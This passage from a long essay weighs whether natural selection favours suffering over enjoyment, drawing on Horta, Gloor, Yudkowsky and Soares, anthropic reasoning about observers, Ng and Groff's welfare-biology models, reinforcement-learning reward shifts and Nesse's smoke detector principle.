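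By their own reasoning, pessimists should count fewer early deaths as another benefit of attachment. When parents have only a few young and care for them, far fewer of them die young. Horta says that if most animals bred this way, there would be relatively little suffering and early death in nature. Parental love causes grief, but it goes with a way of breeding that avoids most of the deaths on which Horta's argument depends.

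### How much suffering counts

Suppose someone could measure all the happiness and suffering in an animal population and found 60 units of happiness and 40 units of equally intense suffering. On a simple utilitarian view, which subtracts suffering from happiness, the total is +20. A person with a suffering-focused view gives each unit of suffering a greater weight, *w*, so the total becomes 60 − 40*w*. This is zero when *w* is 1.5 and negative above that. If *w* is 2, the total is −20, although the animals' experiences are the same. With 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, *w* would have to be more than 9 to make the total negative.

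Horta describes negative consequentialist theories on which no amount of happiness can make up for even a single unit of suffering. Tomasik similarly counts only total suffering when he estimates the effects of spreading life into space.

On other views, it matters who suffers. If a few adults have the 60 units of happiness, and thousands of young that die almost immediately have the 40 units of suffering, the adults' happiness doesn't help the young. Egalitarians object to the inequality. Prioritarians give more weight to the worse off, and sufficientarians hold that an outcome can't be good if some individuals fall below a minimum level of wellbeing. Horta argues that on any of these views, the state of nature could be bad even if it contained more happiness than suffering.

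Two people can therefore agree on every fact about wild animals and still disagree about whether evolution's record is good. Gloor suspects that there is no uniquely correct answer to how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering. But "suffering is the larger product" is a claim about amounts, and a high value of *w* doesn't support it. Someone who accepts the figures of 60 and 40 and sets *w* at 2 should say that suffering matters more even though there is less of it. Anyone who thinks pain is typically more intense than pleasure should include that difference in the units and not count it again in the weight.

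### From functions to totals

These arguments about function, such as that hunger must persist or that selection tolerates arthritis, are reasons to expect more suffering than an efficient design would produce. But they don't measure happiness, so they don't show that we should expect more suffering than happiness. Gloor accepts this, and he quotes Groff and Tomasik as also giving little weight to economic reasoning about evolution. A commenter on his post adds that scientists who study wild animal welfare rarely use these arguments, because they think welfare depends heavily on the species and its way of life.

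Gloor prefers close study of individual lives, and Tomasik suggests doing this by watching videos and reading about animals, then judging subjectively how much pain and pleasure they feel. Another commenter proposes fitting a deer with a small camera and a fitness tracker, and guesses that its life would look better than most people expect. A sceptical reader replies that judgements made after watching animals are no more reliable than evolutionary arguments. That is a fair criticism of judging what animals feel, since a camera doesn't record feelings. But observation can at least replace some of the guesses that the evolutionary arguments rely on, such as how many hours a deer spends looking for food, how often it flees and how long it takes to die.

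## The case that one history predicts little

Optimists and pessimists about evolution both treat life on Earth as a guide to what other indifferent optimizers would produce. Sceptics doubt that it is much of a guide, for two independent reasons. Some think the good products of evolution, such as pleasure and love, depended on how brains happened to develop here, and that another process could get the same practical results without such products. Others point out that nobody is around to assess the histories in which no reflective beings appeared.

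### Curiosity without the feeling

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes a hypothetical creature that wants only to spread its genes. In reply to the objection people sometimes make that it would starve without a separate drive to eat, Yudkowsky says it would eat as long as it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants. It would also explore if it knew that creatures that explore tend to leave more. On this view, a drive is knowledge about what worked for an animal's ancestors, in a form the animal can use without understanding it, so a mind that had the same knowledge in another form would not need the drive.

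*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, develops this argument. It responds to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would share human emotions because they are useful. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that exploring is useful to almost any agent. But human curiosity also includes enjoying finding things out, looking forward to that enjoyment and feeling fond of a raccoon that seems to share it. An agent could explore just as much without any of these feelings by estimating the value of information, meaning how much knowing something would improve its decisions on average.

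Suppose a patch of discoloured soil hides something useful one time in 200, the find would save 500 minutes of work, and digging takes one minute. Digging then saves an average of 2.5 minutes of work, or 1.5 minutes after subtracting the time spent digging. If the agent cared only about saving time, it would dig.

Curious people also find things whose value nobody could have estimated, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculating agent could learn from those cases too. It could notice that oddities often turn out to matter for unforeseen reasons, and decide to always investigate strange squawks from the bathroom and to investigate odd soil when that takes little effort. Human curiosity is a rough policy of this kind, and it suits ancestral conditions better than modern ones. For example, many students find the physics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about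 Thor.

They treat boredom the same way. An agent facing a row of levers with unknown payouts does best to try some of them and then keep pulling the best one until time runs out. Their example is a superintelligence that wants only tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying new recipes, then eats the best one for ever. It would know that a human would be bored, but it would have no reason to care.

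These examples make a good case that an intelligent agent doesn't need to feel curious, but they are weaker evidence about what a process like natural selection would build. Evolution produced rewards long before reasoning, and any optimizer that starts with simple agents and improves them in small steps may well do the same. The resulting agents would have many separate drives, though not necessarily ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but not a certain one. They are more confident that it wouldn't care about human-like curiosity. They add that an AI that began with such a drive might replace it with something more efficient, which no animal has been able to do.

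### Was there any need for pleasure and pain?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that pleasure is necessary, just as they doubt that curiosity is. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats the best human players without enjoying it. They suggest that pain began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. In their account, as behaviour became more flexible, evolution added a central "Don't Do That Again" signal and connected it to the body's sensors for heat and cold. Later, in animals that could predict the results of their actions, expecting pain made the thought of a harmful action unpleasant.

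An agent that could plan from the start might skip these stages. It might want 200 different things, combine them into one score and choose the action with the highest expected score. If the result was worse than expected, it would not need to feel pain to correct its prediction and plan again.

An AI without feelings would also have no reason to acquire them later. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with small titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would not want to change back. But it also foresees that there would be fewer cubes, so it doesn't make the change. A person offered a pill that causes an obsession with titanium cubes should refuse it for the same reason, even though they would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

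The supplement describes the human brain as intelligence layered over a mammalian brain, which is layered over a reptilian one, though it calls this view old-fashioned. Most scientists who compare animal brains have abandoned it, because reptiles and mammals inherited the same main parts of the brain from a common ancestor. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that reflexes came before planning, which is safe to assume.

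The injured squid that lost their wariness under anaesthetic are a more serious difficulty. Octopuses, which are relatives of squid, last shared an ancestor with humans at least 560 million years ago. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes that ancestor as a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. If squid feel pain, then pain either evolved more than once or is extremely old, and either way it does not depend on anything peculiar to the human line. But if squid respond to injury without feeling anything, then something other than pain can serve the same function, as Yudkowsky and Soares say is possible.

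Stockfish is a poor comparison for an animal because it never has to weigh thirst against the risk of meeting a predator. The agent with 200 wants is a better comparison, but it is imaginary.

### Friendship by calculation

*Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, applies the argument to kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. On their account, modelling what others felt made people feel some of it themselves, which is why they wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. A mind built differently from those around it could not predict them this way.

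Even other evolved species might never have come to care about strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Evolution might have given them instincts that distinguish a relative who shares 50% of their genes from one who shares 12.5%. They could then form alliances based on kinship or explicit agreement without ever developing a warmth that might extend to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. This figure reflects how little they think the human case shows, and isn't an estimate from data.

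They also think that culture added its own accidents. Christian belief that all souls were equal before God helped to end most slavery, and they doubt that every possible history would have led people to the same moral view. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's general claim as being that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that it came from natural selection or from training on data.

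### Stable drives and learned values

Human history gives some reason to think that motives are more stable than this. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the usual lesson from contraception, that selecting for one thing produces creatures that want something else. It treats "evolution optimized humans for fitness" as loose shorthand and takes the human case as weak evidence that values can carry over to new conditions. An anthropologist who visited 100,000 years ago would have found people who loved their children, felt empathy and took revenge, and could have correctly predicted that their descendants would do the same in cities.

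In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Pope (2023) emphasises how much animals learn within their lifetimes. The members of a generation together take many billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. Selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope and fellow AI researcher Alexander Turner argue that human values come largely from this learning. Genes can't specify a particular husband or daughter, so they supply fairly crude rewards, and a person learns to love particular people through experience. If that is right, love needn't have required a long series of lucky mutations. A few simple rewards might be enough for a creature that learns well and grows up among others.

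This makes the good products of evolution look less like flukes, but it adds little support to the argument from precedent. Parental love has persisted for 100,000 years, which shows that it lasts once it exists, but not how often it would arise. Learned values also depend on the rewards and the company a creature starts with, and those might differ elsewhere. One participant in the discussion of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worries that rerunning evolution under similar pressures could produce many sets of values that spread genes equally well, and that a world ideal according to one set could be nearly worthless according to another.

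The reply in that discussion is that Turner and Pope want to understand how people come to care about things and reproduce the important part of that process in an AI, not rerun evolution. This could help engineers a great deal. But engineers trying to produce care would not be indifferent optimizers, so their success would not show what an indifferent optimizer would do.

### Who is there to ask?

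In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) criticises what he calls the Panglossian view, that life's progress from simple replicators to creatures with minds and reason gives us good reason to expect evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He objects that an observation selection effect distorts the record, a bias that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them.

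Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it begins, before any creature can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the remaining planets and looks back on billions of years of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so the record alone can't tell them which is true. (Bostrom also argues that even an inevitable rise might not continue, since future competition could favour minds that enjoy nothing.)

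The size of this effect depends on a dispute about probability. Suppose two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. On the hopeful one, reflective beings arise on 50% of living planets, and on the bleak one, they arise on 0.1%. If an outside visitor chose a living planet at random and found reflective beings there, this would favour the hopeful hypothesis by 0.5 to 0.001, or 500 to 1. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) gives the general rule for such a visitor, which is to multiply the prior probability of each possible rate by the rate itself.

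We did not choose Earth at random, however, and could not have found ourselves on a planet without observers. Perhaps all we have learned is that reflective beings exist somewhere. If they arise on each living planet with probability *p*, and there are *M* such planets, the chance that they arise at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. This gives the following results:

| Living planets | Chance on the hopeful hypothesis | Chance on the bleak hypothesis | Ratio |
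|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 to 1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 9.5% | about 10 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1 to 1 |

If living planets are numerous, someone would exist to ask the question under either hypothesis, so our asking it favours neither. Some people go further and take the existence of observers for granted, so they never count it as evidence, even if there is only one planet. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes this position and rejects it, because the paper's own argument depends on counting the existence of life as evidence.

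The self-indication assumption gives a very different answer. It treats your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers, other things being equal. Among a million living planets, 500,000 would have reflective beings on the hopeful hypothesis and 1,000 on the bleak one. If each of these planets has about the same number of reflective beings, the assumption favours the hopeful hypothesis by 500 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 99.8%. Even someone who first thought the bleak hypothesis 99 times as likely would end up favouring the hopeful one by about 5 to 1.

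This result agrees with the visitor's, which is a point in its favour. But the same reasoning can overwhelm almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom consider a hypothesis on which intelligence arises on only one living planet in 10^1000. Even if all the other evidence made this a trillion trillion times as probable as the hypothesis that intelligence arises easily, a person who accepted the self-indication assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. They should also be certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they initially gave the idea any positive probability. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about the universe just by noticing that they exist.

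The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. If the class consists of reflective beings, every member finds that evolution produced them whichever hypothesis is true, so the ratio is 1 to 1.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that someone exactly like you exists by the probability of selecting you from the class. If the class is reflective beings, the first probability is 500 times as large on the hopeful hypothesis and the second is 1/500 as large, so the two cancel out. If the class also includes all the animals that can't reflect, the second probability hardly changes, so the factor of 500 remains. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long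 as the class is large enough for the question, but they leave the formal theory to later work. For now, a reasonable person could give almost any odds between 1 to 1 and 500 to 1.

Even the self-indication assumption gives the hopeful hypothesis only limited support, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, and we see no sign of aliens. If reflective beings were common and able to cross space, some might have settled Earth before humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom note that the assumption therefore favours explanations in which such beings are common but can't travel far, or usually destroy themselves first. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses similar reasoning to suggest that a nearly empty universe may not be a likely place for us to have emerged.

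A ratio of 500 to 1 would also show only that reflective beings are common, and those beings might be miserable or cruel. Moral concern has its own selection effect, because only beings who care about suffering are likely to ask whether evolution has a good record on it. An intelligent species without that concern might study its origins in detail and never raise the question. Our own moral concern is therefore weak evidence that intelligent species usually have it.

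### Evidence that gets past the filter

The selection effect can hide how hard it is for something to evolve only if observers need that thing in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which observers don't need. Suppose it is equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then favours the 100% figure by 100 to 1.

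Traits that evolved separately in several lineages are also useful evidence. Octopuses have memory, large nervous systems and some use of tools, although their common ancestor with humans had almost none of the necessary equipment. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Birds of the crow family last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. People could have existed without any of these animals, so the animals' existence is evidence that this level of intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve on a planet like Earth once nervous systems exist.

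The evidence from separate lineages is weaker if they all benefited from the same unnoticed luck. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in a common ancestor. Nervous systems may have evolved only once. Every lineage on Earth also benefited from the same Sun and the same geology.

The return of sweet taste in birds is a similar example involving reward, though perhaps not enjoyment. Lasting bonds that evolved independently in distantly related lineages would be evidence about attachment. Moral concern is the hardest case, because no other species on Earth is known to argue about the welfare of strangers. Even this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to become so intelligent may prevent others from doing the same. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and Shulman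 and Bostrom count all the other hominids among them.

An example from Brewer and colleagues shows how much a single case should change someone's beliefs when no filter applies. Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. She thinks every possible Welsh share of their combined population is equally likely. If she learns that she was born in Wales, she should raise her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4.

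The same calculation applies to planets. If we knew nothing about how often a trait evolves, finding it on one randomly chosen planet with life would raise the probability that most such planets have it from 1/2 to 3/4. Finding it on three out of three would raise the probability to 15/16. Three lineages on Earth are weaker evidence than three planets because they share so much, and a fair count would also have to include the lineages in which the trait never appeared.

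Timing also suggests that intelligence is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve. If it typically evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of the Sun. Carter therefore inferred that the typical time is much longer, and that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) attributes this to a few "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. One candidate is the origin of eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

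The time Earth had left when humans appeared limits how many hard steps there could have been. In the simplest model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years, and Earth may have had about 1.1 billion left. Among planets that complete seven hard steps before time runs out, only about a fifth would do so as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, about one in 80 would, and with hundreds, almost none would. Shulman and Bostrom add that probably no more than one hard step has occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The limit applies only to steps that are necessary for observers to exist. If intelligent beings can exist without moral concern, we can't infer from the timing how lucky its evolution was.

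Other scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes an alternative model without them. Its lead author, the geomicrobiologist Dan Mills, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets* that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available. If so, reflective beings may be common, and the bleak hypothesis is much less appealing.

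### Marking evolution by its own standards

Yudkowsky's worry about marvelling at what evolution produced would remain even after a complete survey of inhabited planets. Suppose ten planets produced ten intelligent species with different values. One prizes love, another obedience, and a third wants its hive to grow as large as possible. Each species finds that its own history led to the things it admires, and so approves of evolution. Since they would all approve whether or not the results were good, their approval is no evidence that the results are good.

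*The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* considers a defence that appeals to deeper principles, such as the idea that altruism gives life a higher meaning. Yudkowsky replies that this is just another human value, and would not persuade "a ghost of perfect emptiness", a mind with no values. In a comment exchange in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a sceptic asks him whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values. He answers that this was a "moral miracle" and so not really a miracle, because we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us.

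The objection is convincing for music, romance and the love of learning, but much less so for pain. A burned animal's pain is unpleasant in itself, whether or not the animal judges it against an inherited standard. Evolution determined which things hurt, and it could have made sunlight hurt and fire feel pleasant. But it could not have made agony pleasant, because a pleasant experience would not be agony. The suffering of a creature in the hive is bad for that creature, even if the rest of the hive thinks it admirable.

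Yudkowsky could reply that this makes pain bad only for whoever feels it, and that the ghost would still have no reason to care. That may be true, but the argument from precedent is partly about how much good and bad experience an optimizer produces, which a being could judge correctly without caring about it.

The objection has more force when people weigh happiness against suffering. Selection shaped our horror at a gazelle's death as well as our delight in a mother's love, so pessimists can no more claim than optimists to judge independently of its influence. The objection also applies to people who value love or moral concern for its own sake. They can avoid it by valuing these things only for their effects on welfare, but then they have to show that loving makes creatures better off.

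## Does selection favour pleasure as readily as pain?

People's reactions to a gazelle's death are poor evidence about whether gazelles experience more suffering than enjoyment. Instead of relying on such reactions, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to work out which mixture of pleasure and pain would best spread an animal's genes. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), he concluded that suffering should predominate. In 2019, he and another economist, Zach Groff, found a mistake in the proof. The corrected model allows either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

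### Ng's model

Ng begins with an informal argument about early death, much like Horta's, but he also considers adults that never mate. In many species, a few strong males keep the others away from the females. Ng finds it hard to imagine that an animal has a good life on balance if it struggles for a mate and fails.

Ng's formal model treats enjoyment as a reward for success and suffering as a punishment for failure. The bigger the gap between them, the harder an animal tries. Both feelings use up resources such as energy and tissue, and Ng uses this to explain why people feel neutral most of the time. He assumes that each extra unit of feeling uses more resources than the last, and that enjoyment uses about as much as equally strong suffering.

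These assumptions explain why failure would hurt rather than just bring less pleasure than success. Suppose a feeling uses resources equal to the square of its strength. Ten units of pleasure for success and ten units of pain for failure create a gap of 20 and use 100 units of resources each, or 200 in total. Creating the same gap with 20 units of pleasure and no pain would use 400.

Now suppose that *n* animals fail for every one that succeeds. Making failure more painful then costs more than making success more pleasant, because the species produces the pain *n* times as often. Selection should therefore favour strong pleasure for the few and milder pain for the many. If E and S are the strengths of enjoyment and suffering, the best division of resources satisfies

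*n* × E′ = S′

where E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and extra suffering that one more unit of resources would produce. Ng calls this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. Where failure is more common, it hurts less in comparison with the pleasure of success.

So a higher rate of failure means more sufferers, but each suffers less relative to what a successful animal enjoys. Ng thought the number of sufferers would always matter more. He drew a cost curve, marked the best points on it for two failures per success, and considered it easy to see that the suffering of two unsuccessful animals exceeded the enjoyment of one successful animal. He called the general result the Buddhist Premise.

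### The correction

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, give a counterexample. Suppose the strength of a feeling grows as the 3/4 power of the resources spent on it. Each extra unit of resources then produces less feeling than the last, as Ng had assumed. But if *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, the best division of resources makes a successful animal's enjoyment *n*³ times as strong as a failing animal's suffering. With two failures per success, the successful animal has eight units of enjoyment and the two failing animals have two units of suffering between them.

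The Buddhist Premise holds only if returns diminish faster than this. Groff and Ng prove that total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if the square of the feeling also shows diminishing returns. They know of no biological evidence on whether it does, and conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect suffering or enjoyment to outweigh the other.

Horta and other writers on wild animals had cited the 1995 result, often alongside other works that also relied on it. In a summary of the correction, Groff suspects that the result influenced many more people than realise it. The correction affects the informal argument about early death only by suggesting that common kinds of failure might hurt less.

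### A simplified illustration

A simplified version of the model, which is not Groff and Ng's own, shows how much depends on the cost curve. An animal succeeds with probability *p* and feels enjoyment *e*, or fails and feels suffering *s*. A feeling of strength *x* costs *x*^*k*/*k*, so a higher *k* means that strong feelings are relatively more expensive. Selection maximises

*e* + *s* − [*p* × *e*^*k*/*k* + (1 − *p*) × *s*^*k*/*k*]

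The best values are *e* = (1/*p*)^(1/(*k* − 1)) and *s* = (1/(1 − *p*))^(1/(*k* − 1)). Multiplying each by how often it occurs gives the total per animal born. If one animal in 100 succeeds, the results are:

| *k* | Enjoyment of each success | Suffering of each failure | Total enjoyment | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1.005 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 1.02 | 100 | 1.01 |

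Suffering predominates when *k* is above 2, enjoyment predominates when it is below 2, and the totals are equal at exactly 2. (Groff and Ng's counterexample corresponds to a *k* of 4/3.)

The suffering of a failing animal hardly differs between the rows, so nearly all of the change comes from the pleasure of the one animal in 100 that succeeds. When *k* is 1.5, its enjoyment is almost 10,000 times as strong as the suffering of an animal that fails, and it is hard to believe that any nervous system has such a range. If no animal could feel more than 20 units, total enjoyment in that row would drop from 100 to 0.2, and total suffering would be five times as large. The row shows that the sign can change, but it probably doesn't describe a real species.

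However, the illustration also assumes that each animal succeeds or fails only once. A young fish that dies in its first week may already have found food many times. If success means finding food, *p* could be near a half, and when *p* is exactly a half, enjoyment and suffering are equal for every value of *k*. Much of the case for predominant suffering in these models therefore comes from treating a whole life as a single attempt to breed.

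### Species with more intense experience

Groff and Ng also explore a case in which feeling grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Their main reason is an analogy with perception. People who can just tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one need a difference of about 10 centimetres when the lines are around a metre long. Groff and Ng add that reported life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. In a talk about the paper, Groff said that both analogies require huge leaps.

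In this version, each animal has a fixed average budget for producing feelings. The equations imply that a successful animal's enjoyment exceeds a failing animal's suffering by the natural logarithm of *n*. With 99 failures per success, the difference is about 4.6 units, and a bigger budget doesn't change it as long as failing animals suffer at all.

Suppose the budget is small and each failing animal suffers 0.01 units. The 99 that fail suffer about 1 unit in total, and the successful one enjoys 4.6, so enjoyment exceeds suffering. With a larger budget, each failing animal might suffer 1 unit, making the totals 99 units of suffering and 5.6 of enjoyment. This is why Groff and Ng suggest that the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense experience.

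If they are right, the animals whose feelings seem to matter most may also have the worst balance of pleasure to suffering. But the finding assumes that the budget measures the intensity of feelings. Groff and Ng point out that a larger brain might need more resources to produce the same feeling, so a bigger budget need not mean stronger feelings. Groff said in the talk that he wouldn't attach much meaning to the budget. In this version, a higher rate of failure also doesn't always lower average welfare, because its effect depends on the budget too.

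### What the models leave out

Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, warns that the models in both papers are probably deeply flawed. One problem is that nobody knows how having a feeling disadvantages an animal. The disadvantage might be the energy needed to make the brain's chemical messengers, or a side effect, such as being too upset or too delighted to notice a predator. A listener at Groff's talk asked what would happen if strong feelings had no greater disadvantage than weak ones. Groff replied that if feelings had no disadvantage, the model would predict infinite enjoyment and suffering, so something must limit them, but the model may describe that limit badly.

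Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, responded to the talk. She said that there was almost no data to check the model's assumptions or predictions, and that models like this are useful for now mainly as a source of hypotheses. She also pointed out that nearly all worker ants fail to breed, so it is far from obvious that failing to breed makes an ant's life bad.

One prediction is that failure should hurt less where it is more common. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor offers a possible counterexample from people. Those who take more risks and plan less for the future tend to have more conflicts and unstable relationships, so the prediction implies that each setback should hurt them less. Yet people with borderline personality disorder, which Gloor links to this way of living, react to setbacks with unusual intensity. Gloor admits that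 the theory behind the example is contested, and differences between people are weak evidence about differences between species. More generally, he argues that the brain probably has several partly independent systems for seeking rewards and avoiding threats, so an animal with less fear might get hurt more often and still feel each injury just as much.

The models also assume that feelings evolved mainly to reward and punish. Groff and Ng accept that feelings may instead have evolved to focus an animal's attention. In that case, how often an animal fails would matter less than how often it meets a danger or an opportunity that needs its full attention.

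### Where zero lies

In Ng's model, feeling nothing uses the fewest resources, and this sets the zero point between pleasure and pain. Without some such assumption, we may not be able to tell from an animal's behaviour whether its life is pleasant or unpleasant. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn higher numerical rewards, is a simple example.

Suppose an agent can graze for ever by a river, for a reward of −1 per step, or on a hill, for −3. It gives each reward 90% of the weight of the one before. The river is worth −10 in total and the hill −30, so the agent chooses the river. Adding 5 to every reward makes the river worth 4 per step and the hill 2, for totals of 40 and 20, so the agent still chooses the river. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) shows that adding a constant *c* to every reward raises the value of every option by *c*/(1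 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of each reward relative to the one before. Here the increase is 50. Because every option gains the same amount, the ranking and the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) stay the same.

If feelings worked like these rewards, one species' days could range from terrible to bad and another's from good to wonderful, and the two species would behave identically. Selection acts on feelings largely through behaviour, so it would not favour the happier species. This supports Pearce's claim that differences between pleasant states could guide behaviour, but it also means that the need to guide behaviour would not by itself have pushed evolution towards pleasant states.

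The result applies only to tasks that never end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the same shift can change the best policy in tasks that do end. An agent that receives −1 per step until the task ends should finish as soon as possible. If the reward rises to +1, the agent should keep going as long as it can.

A creature that was always miserable, and understood that death would stop the misery, might seek death. Selection would then favour a baseline mood pleasant enough to make life seem worth continuing. This argument gives some support to Browning and Veit's suggestion that being alive may feel mildly good. But it applies only to animals that can foresee death and bring it about, and a strong fear of dying could keep even those animals from seeking death without a pleasant baseline.

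Adding a constant to every reward can also affect how an agent learns. The 2025 paper cites a finding that this is equivalent to starting with higher or lower estimates of what actions are worth. If an agent initially values every action at zero and all its rewards are negative, untried actions look better than those it has tried, so it explores widely. If all its rewards are positive, it tends to stay with the first thing that works. The sign of the rewards could therefore make a difference to a young animal while it is still learning.

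A reward in this sense is only a number, not felt valence. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) considers making all of a robot's rewards positive by adding a large constant. An injured robot would still call for help as before, so if it had been in pain, the change would not seem to have removed the pain. The paper suggests that the true zero might lie where one would be indifferent between having an experience and having none. A person with a kidney stone knows that their experience is below that point, even though a programmer could give the corresponding reward either sign.

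Motivation and mood may be partly separate in animal brains too. Groff and Ng note that dopamine appears to regulate motivation while serotonin seems to play a significant role in mood. An animal's choices can show which of two states it prefers, but usually not whether it likes either.

### Why happiness adapts

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker offer an evolutionary explanation of why people get used to good and bad circumstances. They treat happiness as a tool for comparing options, and assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and can't detect very small differences within it.

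Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. One tree will provide 90 pieces of fruit and another 110. If happiness rose evenly over harvests from 0 to 1,000 pieces, the trees would differ by 0.02, and the forager couldn't tell which was better. If the whole range covered harvests from 50 to 150, they would differ by 0.2, and the choice would be easy. In a richer season, when the trees provide 500 pieces, that scale would be useless unless it moved. Rayo and Becker compare this adjustment to a pupil opening in the dark.

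In Rayo and Becker's model, the best scale is centred on what a person could expect to achieve by choosing well. Past results help set this benchmark, which is why people get used to success. Other people's results also help set it. If everyone gathers little during a drought, a small harvest is no sign of a bad decision. The model also predicts that people get used to their neighbours' success, so a neighbour who has always been richer should bother them less than one who has just overtaken them.

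What remains is mostly a response to luck. Average happiness is the same in every period, regardless of how well the person did before. This fits what is known about people fairly well. *Hedonic Capital* describes a general tendency for wellbeing to return to its usual level after both bad events, such as disability, and good ones, such as winning the lottery.

If other animals adapt in the same way, those in rich habitats may be little happier on average than those in poor ones. Food and safety would then be a less reliable guide to an animal's welfare. But animals probably adapt much less to hunger and injury, because they need to keep noticing them.

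The model does not determine the usual level of happiness. Rayo and Becker let happiness run from 0 to 1 for convenience, but a range from −1 to 0 would produce the same choices. In an appendix, they consider a version where one intermediate level is best for the body and moving away from it harms the body, much as with blood sugar. In their worked example, good and bad luck are equally likely, so happiness rises above this level as often and as far as it falls below it. Selection would then favour pleasure exactly as readily as pain if that level also feels neutral, which the model does not guarantee.

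### False alarms

However, dangers and opportunities may not be equally important. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why anxiety, pain and other defences so often seem excessive. People tolerate smoke detectors that go off when they burn toast because one that missed a real fire would be much worse. Natural selection has produced defences that work in a similar way.

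In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion's attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should run if the chance of a lion is greater than 100/10,000, or 1%. When the chance is just above 1%, about 99 of every 100 escapes will be unnecessary. If the chance is 5%, 100 escapes use 10,000 calories and prevent harm equivalent to losing 50,000, although 95 of the escapes are unnecessary. Better information would reduce the number of false alarms.

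The calculation includes the calories used in a false alarm but not how the fear feels. If each false alarm is frightening, selection will produce animals that feel a great deal of fear for each death avoided. This doesn't show that the fear has to be intense or last long.

The same reasoning applies to opportunities. If searching a patch of ground uses 100 calories and might reveal 10,000 calories of food, an animal should search whenever the chance of finding it is above 1%. Most searches will fail, but looking forward to food may be pleasant. Threats differ from opportunities because a single mistake with a predator can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while few meals matter that much, though some matings might. On the whole, the smoke-detector principle gives a reason to expect more unnecessary fear than unnecessary hope, at least in animals with many predators.

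Nesse adds that doctors can often relieve pain, fever or anxiety safely because the body's response is stronger than the situation requires. Occasionally the response is necessary, as when suppressing a cough after surgery leads to pneumonia. Much useful suffering is therefore useful only on average, and a particular person or animal could do without most of it.

### How people say they feel

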